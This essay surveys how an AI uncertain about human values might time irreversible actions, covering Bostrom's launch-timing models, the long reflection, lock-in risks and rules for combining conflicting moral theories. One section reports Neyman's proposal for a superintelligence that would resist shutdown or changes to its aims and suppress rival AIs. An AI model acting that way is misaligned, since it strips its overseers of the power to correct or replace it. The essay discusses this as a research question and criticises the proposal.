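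The result can reverse when a person decides how much to save. Here, spending is the irreversible choice. The person lives for three periods, knows what first-period savings will earn, and is unsure what second-period savings will earn. Better information before the second decision is a reason to save more now, because the person can use the extra money well. But with better information the person will also manage the money better, and so need less of it to live comfortably later.

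Which effect is larger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. The prospect of better information increases saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, has no effect when it is 1, and reduces saving when it is above 1.

For example, suppose a person has 100 units of money and a relative risk aversion of 2, and cares equally about all three periods. First-period savings keep their value, and second-period savings either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. If the person won't find out which until the end, the best plan is to save 71.1 units in the first period. If the person will find out before deciding how much to save in the second period, it is best to save 70.3 in the first. In this example, the person who expects to learn more spends only 0.8 units more at the start.

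*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) shows that expecting to learn more favours caution in more kinds of problem than economists had generally recognised. Expected learning still doesn't favour caution when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings problem is the same as high risk aversion.

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) considers planners who are using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil and do not know how much later generations will value it. At some unknown date, the value of consuming it will rise or fall by a certain proportion. If the possible changes average out to zero, for example with equal chances of a 50% rise and a 50% fall, the planners should use the oil exactly as fast as they would if they knew tastes would never change.

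The reason is again that the information would not alter any later choice. A change in tastes multiplies the value of all later consumption by the same factor, so later generations would spread the remaining oil over time in the same way whichever change occurred. But for something like a forest, which people value for its existence as well as its timber, uncertainty about future tastes can justify preserving more or less of it, depending on which changes are likely and how large they are.

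Giving the permanent cure is an all-or-nothing decision, at least for each person who receives it, so Epstein's first result applies. But a superintelligence deciding how quickly to use a limited resource could not assume that being unsure of people's values was a reason to use it more slowly.

### Slow answers and agents that avoid evidence

Useful information can arrive too late to be worth waiting for. Suppose each year of waiting loses 1 point, mostly through illness and deaths. A consultation that takes one year and is right 90% of the time leaves an expected 5.8 points. A study that takes three years and gives a certain answer leaves only 5, so the consultation is better despite being less reliable. If the study would take more than four years, the AI would do better to act at once than to wait for it.

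Some agents would refuse information even if it were free and immediate. Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and that designers might prefer an AI that pays special attention to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of choice for such agents. In one version, the agent starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

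This rule values the permanent change at −20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8, so the agent leaves things alone and gets 0. Suppose someone then offers it a free consultation that is right 55% of the time. A yes would raise the agent's estimate of the chance of endorsement to 83%, which is high enough for it to make the change under the same rule. Before listening, the agent foresees a 44% chance of gaining 10 points, a 9% chance of hearing a mistaken yes and losing 20, and a 47% chance of hearing no and staying at 0. Under the rule, this prospect is worth −20 + 0.91² × 20 + 0.44² × 10, or about −1.5. That is less than the 0 it gets without the consultation, so the agent prefers not to listen, because listening might lead it to act on misleading evidence.

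Neth notes that agents can also have reason to turn down free information when they have too little evidence for precise probabilities and use ranges instead. This is awkward for designers, since both these agents and risk-averse ones seem suited to dangerous decisions. But the consultation in the example is barely better than a coin toss. With the 90% consultation, the same risk-averse agent would score listening at about 4.4 points and would choose to hear the answer.

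Neth also doubts that an AI could be certain of updating its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so a real system would have to approximate it. An agent that sees any chance of updating wrongly will face some choices in which it should refuse free information. How much this matters depends on how likely the error is. In the original example, where the AI can get an answer that is certain, acting at once is better only if the AI expects to get that answer backwards more than a third of the time.

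## What does waiting cost?

In the disease example, each year of waiting lost 1 point, mostly through illness and deaths. That figure left out other risks of waiting. A war or an engineered pandemic could break out, or a rival with fewer scruples could act first. The people in charge during the wait could also make their position permanent, which would remove options the delay was meant to preserve.

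Some of these losses are as irreversible as anything the AI might do. Patients who die during a consultation get nothing from its result.

### Two kinds of delay

People can delay building a superintelligence, or a superintelligence that already exists can delay large and irreversible actions. These delays have different drawbacks, though writers on the subject often treat them as one. While people wait to build the machine, nobody has its help, and human researchers must do all the work of making it safe. A machine that delays only large and irreversible actions could still offer treatments that wear off, warn of epidemics and help people think about what they want. People would probably lose less and learn more during a year of its restraint than during a year of waiting to build it. But once the machine exists, its errors and its owners' ambitions are already a danger.

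*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that people can't count on the later delay. If designers fix the machine's values when they build it, they have to settle the moral questions beforehand. If the machine stays open to correction, whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world, and no open discussion would follow. The essay says that some design might avoid both problems, but that it is a long way off.

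### Lives that never happen

The loss from delay may be far greater than a count of patients suggests. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, each able to support 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

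Bostrom argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a minute share of the possible good lives, while an existential risk puts all of them at stake. Bostrom calculated that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

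He reached a different answer for the "person-affecting" view, on which our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and lives that never begin are no loss. If people alive today have some chance of living to benefit from advanced technology, speed matters to them as well as safety, because they may die of old age first.

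### When another year stops being worth it

A simple model shows how long an AI should wait when both acting and waiting are dangerous. Suppose that acting now carries a 10% chance of a permanent error, that each year of learning halves this chance, and that each year of waiting carries a 1% risk of disaster. The chance of a good outcome if the AI acts after *t* years is

$$G(t)=0.99^{t}\left(1-0.10\times 0.5^{t}\right)$$

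Multiplying the chance of getting through the wait by the chance of then acting correctly gives 90.0% now, 94.1% after one year, 95.6% after two, 95.8% after three and 95.5% after four, so three years is best. The first year of waiting reduces the risk of error by five percentage points but adds a 1% risk of disaster. The fourth year would add the same risk of disaster and reduce the risk of error by only about 0.6 points.

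| Change to the model | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 95.8% |
| Yearly risk of disaster is 0.1% | 6 years | 99.2% |
| Yearly risk of disaster is 5% | 1 year | 90.3% |
| Acting now has a 50% chance of error | 5 years | 93.6% |
| Learning cuts the error risk by only 10% a year | 1 year | 90.1% |
| Half of the original error risk never goes away | 2 years | 91.9% |

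A fivefold increase in the starting risk adds only two years of waiting, because each year of learning halves the remaining risk. When the AI learns slowly, even its one year of waiting gains almost nothing. In the last row, some candidate values fit the AI's evidence equally well. This AI should act sooner than the one in the original model, even though it is more likely to be wrong, because waiting can't remove the risk of choosing the wrong one of those values.

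The model assigns the same value to every good outcome, whenever it arrives. That makes sense if the future is very long and the people who die during the wait are a small part of everyone who matters, but it makes much less sense from the point of view of the people who die.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and these deaths are central to Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). For the purposes of the paper, he adopts the person-affecting view and asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

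In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. They have 40 years left on average without it, and Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If superintelligence could add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

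The next version allows a delay during which safety research lowers the risk. The expected number of remaining years, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and *r* is how fast research reduces that chance. The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

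This model is close to the earlier one, except that the yearly danger is now each person's own 2.5% chance of dying. It is best to launch when the remaining risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research removes 10% of the risk each year, that threshold is about 19%. People who start with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years, those who start with 20% should wait eight months, and those who start with 5% should launch at once.

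Most of this impatience comes from the person-affecting premise. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and estimates the yearly risk from everything except AI at 0.1%. With the same 50% starting risk from AI and the same rate of research, that person should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%.

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. When he discounts future years by 3% annually, the recommended wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. It falls to 6.7 when life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 when each extra year of life is also worth less than the one before. He concludes that delays generally stay modest under such changes. But the figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary more when research is slow. If research removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, the recommended waits under the same sequence of assumptions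 are zero, 29 years, zero, and 4.4 years.

A more elaborate version separates the time before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a pause between having it and deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help, and to slow down as they run out of easier problems. For many settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

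If researchers can also test the system during the pause, the best plan is to set a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it?

Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and questions he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do harm, for example by pushing development into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

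These disclaimers don't satisfy Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, and fears that policymakers will take it as advice. He also objects that the model measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. Many people care about later generations, and he doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk.

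His point about preferences is especially hard for a value learner to set aside, because an AI meant to serve people's values has to treat their reluctance about a launch as evidence of those values, even if the launch would raise their life expectancy.

Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom says the chance of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. The simplest model then gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the second launch, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has reason to think the first is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

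Bostrom answers that the simplest model shows only whether a launch raises life expectancy, and ignores how the gains and losses are distributed. He adds that killing people deliberately may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that the 97% figure is little help in deciding what risk people should accept.

### A protected period of reflection

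People who give future generations full weight can justify a far longer wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what it wants, and only then set out to achieve its potential. He argued that humanity should be confident of the broad shape of its aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as changing human biology, as in the disease case. *For A Deep Reflection* notes that he didn't intend the proposal as an exact plan.

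The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. His main reason for imagining such a long debate is that intelligent and morally serious people have confidently held terrible views. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery.

By Bostrom's 2003 estimate, a debate of 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point. But the yearly chance of disaster during the debate would have to be extraordinarily low. Even if it were one in 100,000, the chance of a disaster at some point in those 10,000 years would be almost 10%.

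The debate might also go badly, or never reach an answer. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022) warns that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2021), doubts that philosophers do better work when cut off from practical pressures. He also thinks that some good values may be incompatible, in which case discussion could not produce a single best way to organise society.

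MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim, "viatopia", meaning a society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The long reflection would be one form of it. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he suggests starting with something small, such as a one-month pause in frontier AI development by the leading country. At the end of the month, people could extend the pause if they needed more time. By then they would know more and have better AI advice.

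### How a temporary arrangement could become permanent

The same essay describes how this process could go wrong. A world government might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return would come long before the government had a way to stay in power forever. One reader objected that MacAskill's own example of a global constitution could also bind the world for longer and longer periods, even if its drafters at first adopted it for only a year.

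Advanced AI could remove much of what used to end such arrangements. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions could store their values digitally without copying errors, and replace officials who have their own ambitions with AI systems that they regularly test and reset. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Values might also stabilise without anyone planning it, for instance if people stopped dying and technology stopped changing.

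The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would be especially prone to this. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he argues that many small, correlated choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse, and that preventing such changes for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static society and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

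Bostrom describes how the wait could keep getting longer even if everyone sincerely intends to end it. A swimmer standing at the edge of cold water may decide again and again to go in a little later. Decisions about a launch could follow the same pattern, particularly if the people making them are always fairly young and healthy, which gives them personal reasons to wait.

If a pause lapses on its end date unless people renew it, a minority may be able to end it too early, but if it continues until people agree to stop, a minority can prolong it indefinitely. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its head start for extra precautions, because such a pause has to end when a competitor catches up. At present, though, any such lead is only a few months.

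### What the AI must do in the meantime

A finished superintelligence could make waiting less dangerous by preventing disasters. In the hazard model, lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the best wait from three years to six. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger before making any lasting decisions about the future.

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), Eric Neyman describes how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) might keep the peace between countries while leaving ordinary crime to governments. If it saw one country preparing to invade another, it would first warn that the invasion would fail and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might interfere with its work.

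Stopping an engineered pandemic requires the AI to make very few judgments about values, since almost any plausible account of human values counts a pandemic as a disaster. Preventing invasions requires more, because the AI has to decide which borders to recognize. Neyman accepts that China might join only if the agreement made an exception for Taiwan. He would also have the AI block early claims to other star systems, because he thinks today's governments can't speak for future people. And he would have it prevent "underhanded" negotiating tactics, which requires a view of what fair bargaining is.

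Preventing war would favour some parties over others. Countries now negotiate knowing that they could go to war as a last resort. One reader pointed out that if the AI rules out war, the outcome of every later negotiation will depend on what replaces it. Stocker makes a similar criticism of the long reflection. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on first.

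Neyman's AI would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. He hopes to avoid lock-in by keeping its duties narrow and letting people amend them. But amendments would need a consensus of the major powers, so any one of them could keep the AI in place against everyone else's wishes.

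## How can an agent choose when its candidate values disagree?

Almost all of an AI's candidate values favour stopping an engineered pandemic. On many other decisions they will disagree, and the AI may have to act before it can learn which is right.

In the disease case, suppose that three candidates are left. On the health view, what matters most is how many people recover. The choice view gives more weight to letting people decide for themselves. On the heredity view, altering later generations without their consent is a grave wrong. The AI could make the permanent change in everyone (act A), offer only the treatment that wears off (act B), or offer the permanent change to volunteers (act C). Here are some invented scores:

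| Act | Health view (60%) | Choice view (30%) | Heredity view (10%) | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change everyone | 10 | 4 | −100 | −2.8 | −100 | 105 |
| B: temporary treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C: volunteers only | 8 | 7 | −5 | 6.4 | −5 | 10 |

An act's regret under a view is the gap between its score and the best score available under that view. For example, B has a regret of 5 under the health view because A scores 5 points more.

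Manski observes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that decision theorists agree an agent should avoid dominated acts. An act is dominated if some other act does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. This rules out doing nothing, which scores 0 under all three views while B scores 5. It doesn't help the agent choose among A, B and C, because each is best under one view. Manski adds that nobody can call a choice among undominated acts optimal, only "reasonable".

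### What each rule chooses

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely candidate and ignore the rest, which leads to A. *Moral uncertainty*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the problem with a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and thinks there is a 55% chance that animal welfare has no moral significance. Under this rule the two dishes are equally good, despite a 45% chance that eating the foie gras is deeply wrong.

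The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that the rule also depends on how finely one divides the candidates. If the health view were split into three slightly different versions with a 20% chance each, the choice view would become the most likely, and the AI would switch to C without having learned anything. An AI that follows the most likely candidate can almost always reach a decision, but it ignores everything the other candidates might be right about. It would still choose A if the heredity view scored A at minus a million.

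Dewey's agent maximises expected value across its candidates. It would choose C, because volunteers get most of the benefit that the health view counts and the AI avoids the −100. But it would gamble on A if the chance of the heredity view fell below about 0.35% and the chances of the other two views stayed in the same proportion to each other.

Maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, selects the act whose worst score is highest, which is B. It doesn't use probabilities, so the AI would still choose B if the heredity view had one chance in a million of being correct. A single candidate under which every significant act scores terribly can therefore keep the AI from doing anything significant. But maximin doesn't always favour inaction. If the only options were A and leaving the disease alone, and leaving it alone scored −200 under some candidate, maximin would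 select A.

Minimax regret selects the act whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\;\max_{U}\;\Big[\max_{b}U(b)-U(a)\Big]$$

Here *U* runs over the candidates, and *a* and *b* over the available acts. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that an act's largest regret measures how far it could be from the best choice. In the table this rule also picks B, but the two rules often pick different acts. Suppose a familiar treatment is worth between 3 and 4 points and a new one between 2 and 9. Maximin selects the familiar treatment because its worst case is 3 points and the new one's is 2. But the familiar treatment could turn out as much as 6 points worse than the new one, while the new one could turn out at most 2 points worse than the familiar one, so minimax regret selects the new one.

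If the AI can treat different patients differently, minimax regret recommends a mixture. By Manski's formula, 75% of patients would get the new treatment, which would reduce the largest regret to 1.5. A mixture is less helpful when, under one candidate value, altering even one family's heredity is the wrong to avoid.

Minimax regret makes an AI cautious only when the largest possible loss comes from acting. If the health view scored A at 200 instead of 10, the AI could lose up to 195 points by choosing B but only up to 105 by choosing A. It would then choose A and change everyone's heredity, even if the health view had a probability of just 1%.

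### Scores without a common unit

All of this assumes that a point is worth the same in every column. If the heredity view's scores are multiplied by ten, A scores −1,000, B scores 50 and C scores −50. An AI that was certain of the heredity view would behave as before. But for an AI that averages the three views, the expected value of C falls from 6.4 to 1.9 and that of B rises from 5 to 9.5, so it switches from C to B. Any factor above 2.4 has this effect, and dividing the heredity scores by 32 would give A the highest expected value. The choice of unit can therefore make any of the three acts best.

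The worst-case rules have similar problems. Minimax regret switches from B to C if the heredity scores shrink by more than half. Maximin depends on where each scale has its zero. It also switches to C if 100 is added to all three heredity scores, even though the gaps between them stay the same.

An AI can't learn the scale of a person's rewards by observing their behaviour. In the noisily rational model of choice, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. The scale doesn't matter when there is only one candidate, but when the AI averages several, doubling one candidate's rewards gives that candidate more influence on the result.

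The AI could instead look for something the candidates agree on. All three views in the original table put the temporary treatment 5 points above doing nothing, so the AI could use that gap as a shared unit. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) show how this approach can fail. They compare utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both theories count saving two identical people as twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one more person looks like a natural unit.

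Suppose the prioritarian values each life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. The gain is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals about 16.5 utilitarian points. The exchange rate depends on who gets the drug, and neither theory gives a reason to prefer one rate over the other.

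### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Without a fixed unit, nothing limits how large one candidate's scores can be. Suppose the heredity view had one chance in a million but scored A at minus a billion. It would still lower A's expected value by 1,000 points, far more than the other two views could add. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls it "fanaticism" when an improbable view with extreme scores dominates the choice in this way.

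A far-fetched candidate that rates every intervention as an atrocity can stop an AI from acting, and one that assigns astronomical value to some reckless project can make it gamble. A value learner with a large pool of candidates is likely to have both kinds.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections, that any threshold is arbitrary and that small risks add up. An AI that ignored a one-in-10,000 risk on 10,000 separate occasions would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

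Another option is to put an upper and a lower limit on every candidate's scores. But near the upper limit, saving more lives would add almost nothing to the score, and it is hard to see why saving one person should matter less because others are already safe.

There is also an argument that fanaticism is sometimes right. An agent could help one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of helping all of them, each by a larger amount. Each person has the same chance of being helped either way but would gain more if helped by the gamble, so the gamble seems better for everyone, even though it will almost certainly help no one.

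### Giving each candidate a say

If there is no true exchange rate between candidates, the AI could give each one influence in proportion to its probability, whatever its units. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available acts as equal for all theories. Among acts A, B and C, each candidate's best act then scores 1 and its worst scores 0. After weighting by probability, C gets 0.75, A 0.60 and B 0.20. Multiplying the heredity scores by ten no longer changes these totals.

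MacAskill and his co-authors reject this method because it gives some theories far too much influence. They imagine a woman who has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges over all possible acts, the lie counts as heavily as 10 billion lives of agony, so she mustn't tell it. The same would be true if her confidence in the rule against lying were 0.000001%.

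They prefer variance voting, which equalises how widely each theory's scores spread around their average, rather than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The agent subtracts the theory's average from each score and divides the result by the theory's standard deviation. For the scores in the table, this gives C 0.56, A 0.22 and B −0.78.

The result can depend on how one counts the options, since listing two equivalent versions of an act separately changes the spread. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, which would be split among its versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is a principled way to assign these sizes.

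Equalising the scales stops an improbable candidate from dominating, so the AI doesn't freeze, but it also discards the warning that an option may be catastrophic. This is a more serious problem when the act is irreversible. If the health view rose to 75% and the choice view fell to 15%, both methods would choose A over B and C, even if the heredity view scored A at minus a million.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) tests two voting methods on simulated trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and the agent can divert it so that it hits one bystander instead. The agent divides its confidence between utilitarianism, which counts all harm, and a theory that counts only harm the agent causes.

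Ecoffet and Lehman describe a method they call Nash voting. Each moral theory gets the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the agent weights the votes by its confidence in the theory. They trained competing players to cast the theories' votes. When the players faced a single trolley problem, both spent all their votes on it, so the theory the agent had more confidence in won regardless of how many people were on the track. When a second trolley problem was to follow, the players saved some votes if little was at stake, and the number of people on the track began to affect the outcome.

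Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranked pushing first and doing nothing last, the other theory ranked them the other way round, and both ranked diverting second. Apart from minor glitches in training, the agent never chose to divert under Nash voting. Under variance voting, it diverted the trolley when its confidence in the two theories was similar.

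But irrelevant options can change the result of variance voting. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people and that neither theory would ever select, the agent often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The extra action widened the spread of the utilitarian values, so the difference between one victim and several became small after normalising. A superintelligence would always have terrible options available, and its decisions could depend on which of them its designers had listed.

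Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, shows that no deterministic voting method can avoid all such faults unless one voter always decides. *Moral Uncertainty* accepts some sensitivity to irrelevant options as the less serious fault. Adjusting the probabilities of the candidate theories to suit the situation could introduce a worse one. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that, with a broad class of combination rules, such adjustments can lead an agent to prefer one act to another even when every theory ranks the second higher.

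### Choosing without probabilities

Voting and expected value both require a probability for each candidate. When several reward functions fit all the data equally well, those probabilities come from the designers' starting assumptions. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need them. It considers every reward function that fits the data (the feasible set) and makes the choice whose worst-case loss is smallest. When the choice is a policy, the loss is regret, so the method is minimax regret over the feasible set.

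In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees, and an algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right on a road over always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave a feasible set in which the answer could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function from the set, as most existing methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64.

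The algorithm also reports the 0.82, which may be more useful than the estimate. The range includes negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't even establish that Alice prefers steering right. An AI could treat a large worst-case loss as a reason to collect more evidence before acting.

A small worst-case loss is reassuring only about the options considered. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small loss doesn't show that the system has learned people's values accurately, and that the bound generally doesn't apply to a different set of options. An AI that gained new powers would have new options, so it would have to redo the calculation.

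The feasible set can also be too broad to give any guidance. If it contains both the rational and the anti-rational reading of the patient who declines treatment, then helping the patient decline and getting the patient treated each have a largest regret of 1, so minimax regret cannot choose between them. Maximin would have the patient treated, but only because both readings happen to score accepting treatment at 0. Someone has to exclude the absurd readings before either rule is safe to use. Neither rule can guard against values missing from the set, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory assumes a complete list of possibilities.

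### Making the objective uncertain on purpose

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that designers of high-stakes systems should preserve some of the disagreement between candidate values, because no single ranking of outcomes could be right by human standards.

His evidence comes from population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. In one case, the conditions are roughly these:

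- A population is better than another of the same size if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than everyone in the other.
- Making everyone happier and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be no worse for everyone to share a level in between.
- Some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.

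The conditions rank the populations in a circle, where each is at least as good as the one before it and one is strictly better. An AI that learned its ranking from human judgments would run into the same contradiction.

Eckersley proves that a cycle of conflicting intuitions requires a minimum amount of uncertainty. Suppose people intuitively judge X better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Every ranking violates at least one of these judgments, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1, and at least one must be a third or more. For a cycle of *n* judgments, at least one probability must be 1/*n* or more. If the AI instead leaves some comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two undecided.

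An AI that can't tell which of its options is better can end up doing nothing. Eckersley lists ways out, including asking a human, choosing at random and doing more research, and calls none of them ideal. If the AI can estimate how likely each action is to be best, it could take the likeliest one when it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask a human. But this rule ignores how bad a mistake would be. In the table, A has a 60% chance of being best and C has 30%, a lead of 30 points. The AI would take A, changing everyone's heredity, if the required margin were 20 points, but would ask if it were 40.

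Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others, except those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and the conjecture looks doubtful for an agent like Dewey's, whose objective is effectively fixed once it has nothing more to learn.

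## What has the debate over the precautionary principle shown about cautious action?

Regulators have long had to decide about pesticides, drugs and pollution before scientists knew how dangerous they were. Many have appealed to the precautionary principle, a family of rules often summed up as "better safe than sorry". West Germany adopted an early version in its environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The regulators were mostly unsure about facts, but some of the problems they met also affect an agent that is unsure about values.

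### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from putting off cost-effective measures against a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" merely because scientists are not yet certain. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat to human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

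*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes an even stricter "prohibitory" version, which Sunstein takes from the law professor Richard Stewart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions share three parts: a harm, some uncertainty about it, and a response.

| Version | How bad must the harm be? | How much evidence is enough? | What follows? |
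|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Prohibitory | Substantial | An uncertain potential for harm | Ban the activity unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |

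Each part can vary separately. One rule might ban an activity, but only on overwhelming evidence of disaster, while another might require a warning label on slight evidence of a minor harm. Neither rule is obviously stronger, and *There is no core to precaution* argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength.

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, which he considers a truism. It is still worth stating, because some people reject it. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem.

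### The paralysis objection

Sunstein argued, and repeated in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Tightening the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. Keeping the old limit risks those lives, so the principle forbids it. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that high treatment costs had already closed some local water companies, and that their customers had dug wells with even more arsenic in them. The principle therefore forbids the tighter limit too.

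The disease case has the same problem. The permanent change might wrong later generations, leaving the disease alone lets patients die, and even a temporary treatment might have dangerous side effects.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses from a new activity more than missing its benefits, and they tend to assume nature is harmless until somebody interferes with it. Someone who thinks this way would see the permanent change as a risk and the disease as how things are.

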